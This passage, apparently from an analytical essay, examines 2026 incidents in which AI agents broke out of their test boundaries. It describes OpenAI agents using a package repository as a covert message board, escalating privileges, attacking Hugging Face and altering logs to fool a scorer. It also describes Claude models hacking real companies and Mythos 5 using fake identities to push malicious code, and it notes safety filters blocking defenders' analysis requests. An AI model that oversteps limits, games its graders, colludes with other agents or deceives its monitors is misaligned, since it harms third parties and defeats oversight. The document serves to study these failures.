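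Defences that would have worked are often missing, which weakens this claim. SANS Institute itself warns against taking comfort from the ordinary techniques, because they succeed constantly wherever basic security work is unfinished. Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. Even well-placed controls may stop only part of an attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained 136 keys. In the AISI case, the malicious code failed because one person read it and rejected it. Lagonsin quotes a head of engineering who finds this both reassuring and alarming, since "the margin was thin".

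Defenders also cannot count on the next intrusion being as easy to notice, because nobody had told these agents to avoid detection. McKerchar accepts that stealth is the more important question. He expects it to be hard for models to learn, partly because there is no public collection of stealthy attacks to train on, and partly because training built around coding tasks does not reward avoiding detection. The second reason looks doubtful because the July agents tried to fool their scorer, though that falls well short of hiding from a security team.

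In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. Defenders will also have better models by then, but these will help only if they carry out defenders' requests. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests, and the staff had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

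### Who gets the blame

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the fourth claim most forcefully in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved risk helping the company defend itself, because the incident then looks new and impossible to foresee. They would start instead by asking who loosened the rules, who saw the alerts and who chose to continue. By their count, about nine weeks passed between OpenAI's first sign of trouble and its final shutdown of the experiments. They find no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents.

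Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, also objects to the word "rogue", and uses the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" to describe how designers, deployers and customers pass responsibility to one another. The Associated Press has told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Goncalves De Oliviera suspects that companies also have a commercial motive for publicising their own models' flaws, because doing so makes them look responsible and the strict rules that follow may be hardest on smaller competitors.

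Talk of rogue AI may also distract from people who use AI to attack others. Veiga recalls Anthropic's 2025 report that hackers, very likely working for a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Mitchell thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of agents like the ones that escaped from the company.

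The sceptics have a good case against the word "rogue", but some of the behaviour it is used for is strange however it is worded. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait. Moody also describes agents that pressed one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and admits that it is hard to see what other words would describe this.

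Whether a company is to blame is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous. A company can be negligent precisely because its model is dangerous, and the more predictable the model's behaviour was, the weaker the company's excuse. The rogue framing has not prevented investigations of OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, although they think the same framing appears in those inquiries too. McKerchar thinks the same controls stop people and agents, which suggests that defenders rarely have to choose between stopping human attackers and stopping agents. One of the few exceptions is work on whether a model hides its aims, which would do nothing against a human thief.

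The nine-week delay supports both sides. It suggests that OpenAI could have stopped its agents much sooner, as Nguyen and colleagues believe. But the delay also makes it easier to imagine a company that misses or plays down what its own agents are doing, which the inside argument requires.

### Many steps and many attempts

Sceptics can also argue that too many things have to happen before anyone loses control. With a one in two chance for each of the chain's four uncertain links, the chance of all four happening was about 6 in 100. The agent also needs some reason to try, and counting that as a fifth independent step, again at one in two, halves the figure to about 3 in 100. The one in two is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chances.

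The reply is that agents run many times. Suppose, again for illustration, that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent runs is then 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Large AI companies carry out far more than 1,000 runs.

The first sum covers a single attempt, while the second covers many. Even the sceptics' 3 in 100 chance would grow to about 96 in 100 over 100 independent attempts. But both sums depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which is unlikely to hold in either.

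The agents' skill, for example, affects every step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they are skilled enough to succeed at each step 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they succeed at each only 10% of the time. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, compared with 3% if the steps were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance, which supports the sceptics. If every success alerts the defenders, so that the chances of the successive steps fall from 50% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance that all five succeed is only about 0.12%.

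Runs of the same model also have a lot in common. If either every copy has a reason to try or none does, more attempts make no difference when none does, and the 96 in 100 chance over 100 attempts drops to about 50 in 100. If one hidden fact determines how every run will end, 1,000 runs are no more dangerous than one, so the 63 in 100 chance falls to 1 in 1,000. However, agents that pass on their discoveries increase the risk from later runs. If the chance of disaster per run starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles after every 250 runs, the total chance over 1,000 runs is about 98 in 100. Defenders can lower that figure if they learn from the early failures.

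The few real counts available differ widely, so a single rate tells us little. Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Some of the gap arises because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits. AISI's cases were also far from independent, because they came from a single challenge, one model was responsible for 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and some agents reused material that others had left behind. Neither figure is a rate of loss of control, since crossing a boundary is only an early step towards it.

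### Four questions that divide the sides

More arithmetic will not settle the dispute without better facts about the steps. The sides disagree mainly about four things:

- **Motive.** Do models cross boundaries because they misunderstand what is allowed, because it raises their score, or because they are pursuing something beyond the task? The sceptics' first claim would be in trouble if agents kept resisting limits with no score at stake.
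- **Reach.** How close have agents come to model weights, or to company computers on which they could run unmonitored copies? An agent can break into many organisations without getting near either.
- **Survival outside.** Could an escaped copy find enough hardware and keep it? John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this is "completely unrealistic", because the smartest models need massive data centres and few other places could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, thinks that a model could rent processors from a cloud provider or use them without the paying customer noticing.
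- **Removal.** How quickly do people notice an intrusion, and can they end it for good? AISI contained its incident within about an hour, while OpenAI found one last copy of its research models still running six days after it had begun to shut them down.

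## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 8 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent in a training run at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not fetch the files. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agent reasoned about the problem for a long time, then tried to reach the internet by breaking into an internal package repository, one of the few tools it could access. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in the repository.

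Nobody had asked the agent with the spreadsheet to hack anything, so this episode casts some doubt on the view that the July agents attacked because OpenAI had told them to hack.

Of the three main accounts, only OpenAI's report goes back to May. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the week of the attack and draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion from the victim's side.

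### A package repository becomes a message board

OpenAI had set up the repository partly as a security measure. Agents in training and testing often need to install software, and an internal repository let them do so without contacting public sites. Many separate workloads used the same credential to access it.

On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them read and write in the same place, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. Agents in separate sandboxes could now pass on what they learned.

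By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach outside internet sites through the repository, partly using information from the message board. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym found another, previously unknown flaw and used it to give the shared credential administrator privileges. They created their own administrator accounts, and within days they could run their own code on the repository.

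On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the repository down. Staff found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credential from new workloads and let the tests resume on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, which used folder names as messages.

The shared credential was convenient for the agents but not essential, because for the second board they needed only the basic permission to install packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that the repository software was not specifically designed to keep its users' activity separate. Removing the credential did not fix that weakness.

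OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the activity had been in training during the weeks when the first board and the internet route existed, which may also explain why the agents recovered so quickly. In rare cases, agents had learned to use such improvised channels during training, which reinforced the habit. Rebuilding the repository wiped the old notes but did not change what the model had learned.

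### How the group organised itself

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that was stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help, which started the main board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and one of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board.

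About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task arrived and began to coordinate the others. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often gave parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs and for telling others to keep away from shared equipment, but they did not always follow these rules and sometimes came into conflict.

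The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched (6% if the total was 20,000, for example). They were not a random sample, because the agents that looked around the repository usually had impossible tasks.

### What the agents were after

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited in practice, and the makers of the test could not always tell this in advance. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

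Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they did not simply submit the flags. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to notice where the flag first appeared. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

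The group now had to make a cheat look like honest work. Agents tried to replace the target software with a version they could beat, alter the records of their runs, and tamper with the scoring. They hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might show them how the scorer worked.

About 700 agents broke into another company to help get round a check they feared. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

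The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions" (quoted in trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, 2026). OpenAI also reports that they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think learning how to trick the scorer mattered more. Their reading seems better supported, because they had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to work from what the agents did on its systems. Many of the agents were also confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

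Some later evidence also supports this. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent report based on data the agents left on public websites, describes agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their evaluation. But agents also took private benchmark files, and some of the several hundred agents were probably looking for answers.

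### From exposed tokens to administrator access

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandboxes. One of them tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package repository instead.

The agents also found an outside computer to work from. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in, and an agent took control of it. Hugging Face at first misstated the application's origin. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later clarified that an unknown third party had deployed it and that the maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved.

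On 10 July, an agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the message board. With these tokens, the agents could act as ordinary users and upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers would then process.

OpenAI reports that agents found six exposed tokens on 26 May and 14 on 10 July, and it has no evidence connecting the May episode to the later attack. Wijk and colleagues describe the July find without giving a number. Neither count includes the 136 keys that agents obtained from Hugging Face's own stores.

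Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's internal credentials. A second agent repeated the result and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its first command on a worker, one of the processes that Hugging Face uses to read datasets. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers.

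They went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed as one system, in less than 13 hours. According to trackr.live, they rarely needed another software flaw after the initial break-in. They mostly used valid credentials with broader rights than the work required.

One example was a connector, part of Hugging Face's system for managing access to its clusters. Just before midnight on 11 July, an agent used a compromised worker's credential to read the connector's secret. With that secret, it could list about 54 destinations and inspect a cluster with administrator-equivalent rights. A process that reads datasets has no obvious need for such access. Forkast reports that Hugging Face has since given the connector separate credentials for each cluster, so one secret should no longer give such broad access.

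Over the next day and a half, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and private benchmark data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. On 13 July, they changed one of the private code repositories and proposed the change to its maintainers, but it never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download, and the company verified that its published software was clean.

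Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed, but together they gradually opened a path. This is close to the argument from many attempts. A failed action usually set the agents back little, and when one succeeded, they posted it to the board, where hundreds of others could build on it.

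The sceptics' view that these were ordinary security failures fits the exposed tokens, the widely shared credential and the connector. It fits the package repository less well, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws there. Installing patches promptly would not have fixed those flaws, since no patches existed yet.

### Why so many agents joined in

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised this was outside the scope of their tasks and unethical. They joined because they expected the research to be broadly useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Swarm traces reports that they also ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive.

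An ordinary agent might be much less likely to join an attack than the 90% figure suggests. Many of these agents had been looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, and by 11 July it was full of messages from others that had already joined. Still, the figure does show that recognizing a boundary did very little to stop these agents from crossing it once a large group was doing so.

In one of the group's risky experiments, several agents volunteered to try to take down the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether the modified version would load in its place. If it did not, the volunteer would almost certainly fail its task. The coordinator appointed long-running agents to recruit for such experiments, and the recruiters could be insistent. One recruiter approached an agent that had already seen its flag and told it that it had no score left to lose and its sacrifice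 would save hundreds.

OpenAI has a plausible explanation for this willingness to help other agents. It trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, where cooperation helps them succeed, and it believes this habit carried over to channels it had not approved. If so, the agents did not need a shared long-term plan, or even much of a reason, to help one another. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but less so for a company that wants to use agents to monitor other agents, because the monitors might help the agents they are supposed to watch.

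Agents also tampered with some records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

### The two models involved

An internal research model carried out most of the attack. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

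OpenAI reviewed this model's training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. It was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during training.

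GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers can use, played a smaller part. Its agents posted on the message board, and one repeated the break-in on a different Hugging Face worker. That agent could read some information about the machine, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further. Other GPT-5.6 agents used credentials to read rows from private datasets. The experimental model found most of the ways in, but it does not account for the whole incident.

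OpenAI was running both models under different conditions from those in its public products. It had reduced the safeguards and given some agents far more reasoning time than those products allow. Agents that could work longer were more likely to end up on the message board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%.

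That is good evidence for the sceptics' point about unusual test conditions, at least for customers. However, the result comes from the company that sells the product, and the reduction may not always be that large. The result also shows how much of the restraint came from instructions and surrounding software. A developer that removes these to measure what a model can do depends on its other barriers, which failed in July.

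### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They obtained the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. Few outside researchers have had this much access to a misalignment incident, though it was still limited.

OpenAI limited the investigators' scope to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and the later attack on its systems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The account of how the first message board arose in May therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own claims.

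OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that no redaction affected anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000.

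The counts of who did what are best treated as estimates, because the amount of material made it hard to analyze, and error-prone AI agents running on one of the models involved in the incident did much of the analysis. With hundreds of agents and tens of thousands of messages involved, only a very large error would change the overall picture. But the analysis could easily have missed a rare event, such as a few agents pursuing a different aim from the rest.

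The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, so they provide little evidence about the thousands that had not. Conclusions about motive also depend on whether the agents wrote down their real reasons. There is some reason to think they did, because they discussed their cheating very openly and, although they were keen to change the record of their actions, showed no interest in changing that of their reasoning.

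Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the main account but suggests that it is incomplete. Swarm traces describes over 80,000 scripts and other payloads recovered in September from links that had stayed public for more than two months. Hugging Face had not known about the links, though it said that their contents duplicated material it had already seen. Swarm traces also cites an earlier report that OpenAI agents had used several outside websites to share answers to other tests.

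### How far along the chain the agents got

The incident clearly shows the first two steps from access to loss of control. Without anyone directing them, agents that began with permission to install software gained administrative access at a company that had no part in the test.

The attack on Hugging Face does not show the third link, because OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its weights or starting another copy of itself. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and Hugging Face's workers ran scripts that carried out the agents' commands. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to query other language models through Hugging Face's services, but querying a model that someone else runs falls far short of a rogue deployment. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, most seriously on 19 July, and those actions are more directly relevant to this link.

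The agents' administrator accounts on the repository persisted for more than a week, and information on the message board remained available after the agents that wrote it had stopped. But many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply that day, partly because the agents lacked useful results about the scorer. Other agents continued into 13 July, but they too depended on computing time that OpenAI was providing for the test.

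Growth is the link in the escape argument where the numbers are most likely to mislead, because they look like the start of a runaway population. The group grew from one agent to about 1,200 in five days as agents that OpenAI had launched for its own tests found the board. The group did not have to find hardware, pay for it or install a working copy of a model.

The incident gives more support to the inside argument. Hundreds of agents broke rules to get one another's help, much as the argument's first premise requires, and they did so only for a test score. They did not need to start new agents to get that help because OpenAI kept launching more.

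## Whether models cross boundaries by mistake or by choice

OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but joined in anyway to help one another pass a test. In other 2026 incidents, models that broke into real companies wrote in their reasoning that the targets were part of an exercise. If the models sincerely believed this, clearer instructions and properly sealed test environments might prevent most such incidents, but developers have a harder problem if the models would have gone ahead regardless.

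There are four main explanations for why a model crosses a boundary: it may believe it is in a simulation, it may be reward hacking, it may be reckless (willing to risk harming others to finish a task), or it may be scheming. These can overlap. For example, a reckless model may persuade itself that it is in a simulation because that lets it continue.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs where its Claude models could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth that the review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and reported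 in September that it had found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, they did. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

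Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

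During an exercise, an internal research model's target machine was shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It tried to abandon the task seven more times, and in the meantime it gained administrator access to a machine that belonged to someone else and read one person's private information. This case looks the most like an accident, although the model's reasoning contains no question about whether it had permission to attack the machine.

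Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. This case is less informative about motive because the break-in alone does not show whether the model had identified the company as real.

### What changed between July and September

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It pointed out that the models had false information about their internet access, and that a realistic target does not prove an exercise has gone wrong, because good exercises are realistic. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

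Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It admitted that Claude's own statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It still found that the models had only been trying to solve their exercises, and it did not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment.

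Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers took an incident transcript, edited what the model had seen at one point, and reran the model from there many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Signs that the target was real mostly did not stop the model. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, these signs raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

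Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. Early on, it recognised that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

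The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By its 250th action, about 15% did, and when it published the package, almost none did. An agent that was only learning about its surroundings should have acknowledged this more often over time, because the evidence that those surroundings were real kept growing.

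The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have mattered too. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, but in 75% of its answers it mistakenly wrote that it had permission to attack. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system barring access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was therefore easy to correct, but it almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

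The research model's decision to stop encouraged Anthropic in July, but it may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that chance applied independently to every further ten actions, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. A more encouraging result is that when the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the same model gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

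### AISI's case, with the internet open on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they were not misinformed about it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, they took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. OpenAI reports that one of Sol's two actions was reusing a token that another developer's agent had left in public.

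In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

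Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it also had no instruction to leave real people alone. AISI had previously thought models with alignment training didn't need such an instruction. Mistakes in some of the prompts had made the challenge look impossible to solve within its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs without those mistakes.

The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests that it thought they were characters in the exercise. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited a summary of earlier work that the agent had written just before the attack. They added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly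 about the maintainer.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after sixteen, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one blunt statement was enough to stop the model from using its original route. Position may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last output before the model's next move, while AISI's additions were in a long summary. Anthropic's scope reminders also became less effective after a few turns.

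Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that didn't match their answers. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

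The models also tended to make mistakes that favoured carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and saw none that the maintainer was real. If the models had made these mistakes through confusion alone, they would presumably have made some in each direction.

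*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment of the AISI incident found severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. However, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

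AISI's results give some reason to suspect that awareness of being tested affects whether models attack. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in these experiments, and its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be a test of its alignment. A model that thinks it is being tested on hacking may feel free to attack, while one that thinks its own conduct is being tested may hold back. In the second case, the good result may not carry over to a situation the model takes to be real.

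### Differences between models

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios to see how often its models would repeat this behaviour. In the hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario gave models ordinary coding work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox. The last was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic gives these rates:

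| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Attacks on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
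| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward-hack | not given | not given | 38% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, but its figures show Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often. The newest models do much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The clearest improvement is in the sandbox scenario. Rates vary widely across models, from 12% to 82% in the hacking exercise and from 0% to 70% in the sandbox scenario, so such behaviour does not seem to be an unavoidable result of giving a language model tools and a goal.

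The absolute rates are probably too high. The AI system that ran the scenarios was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in only 21% of its runs in AISI's test, compared with 82% here. All such simulations also have the problem that a model is correct if it concludes that nothing around it is real.

UK AISI used a similar method on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other language models simulated everything Astra did, and Astra's filters against cyberattacks were off. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the challenges were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by chance. Astra attacked projects outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol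 or GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two findings could both be right, because most coding tasks have an honest solution, while AISI's scenarios give the model a hard target after earlier failures. A model could easily behave better on ordinary coding tasks while becoming more aggressive in scenarios like AISI's. Sol's record suggests that a model's average behaviour is a poor guide to what it does when it is stuck.

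### Work that does not involve hacking

All the incidents so far came from training or tests, and most of the models had been told to hack something. For that reason, Anthropic thought in September that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Its own sandbox scenario gives some reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59% of runs, although the tasks were in software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and running online services. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour is not unique to cybersecurity work.

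The models could not finish these tasks within the limits, so the rates do not measure how often a model would do this in everyday work, where most tasks can be solved honestly. But impossible tasks also arise by accident, as happened when the OpenAI agent could not fetch its spreadsheet files in May. That matters for the inside argument, which is about agents doing a company's everyday work.

### Evidence for the four explanations

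One can separate the explanations by changing a model's situation and seeing what stops it:

| Explanation | What should stop the model | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a simulation | Good evidence that the target is real | Whether the action improves a score |
| Reward hacking | No score to gain, or a reward for admitting failure | Evidence of harm outside the task |
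| Recklessness | A direct order, or permission to give up | Evidence of harm without an order |
| Scheming | Perhaps only the presence of people watching | Whether the task is over |

A sincere belief that it was in a simulation seems to explain only part of what Mythos 5 did. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model never caused severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real. In 76% of the harmful runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. But the resampling experiments suggest that the model often adopted this belief because it allowed the model to continue.

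Training may have made that conclusion easy to reach, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this fact to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's card. The excuse can also persuade other AI systems. An Anthropic monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

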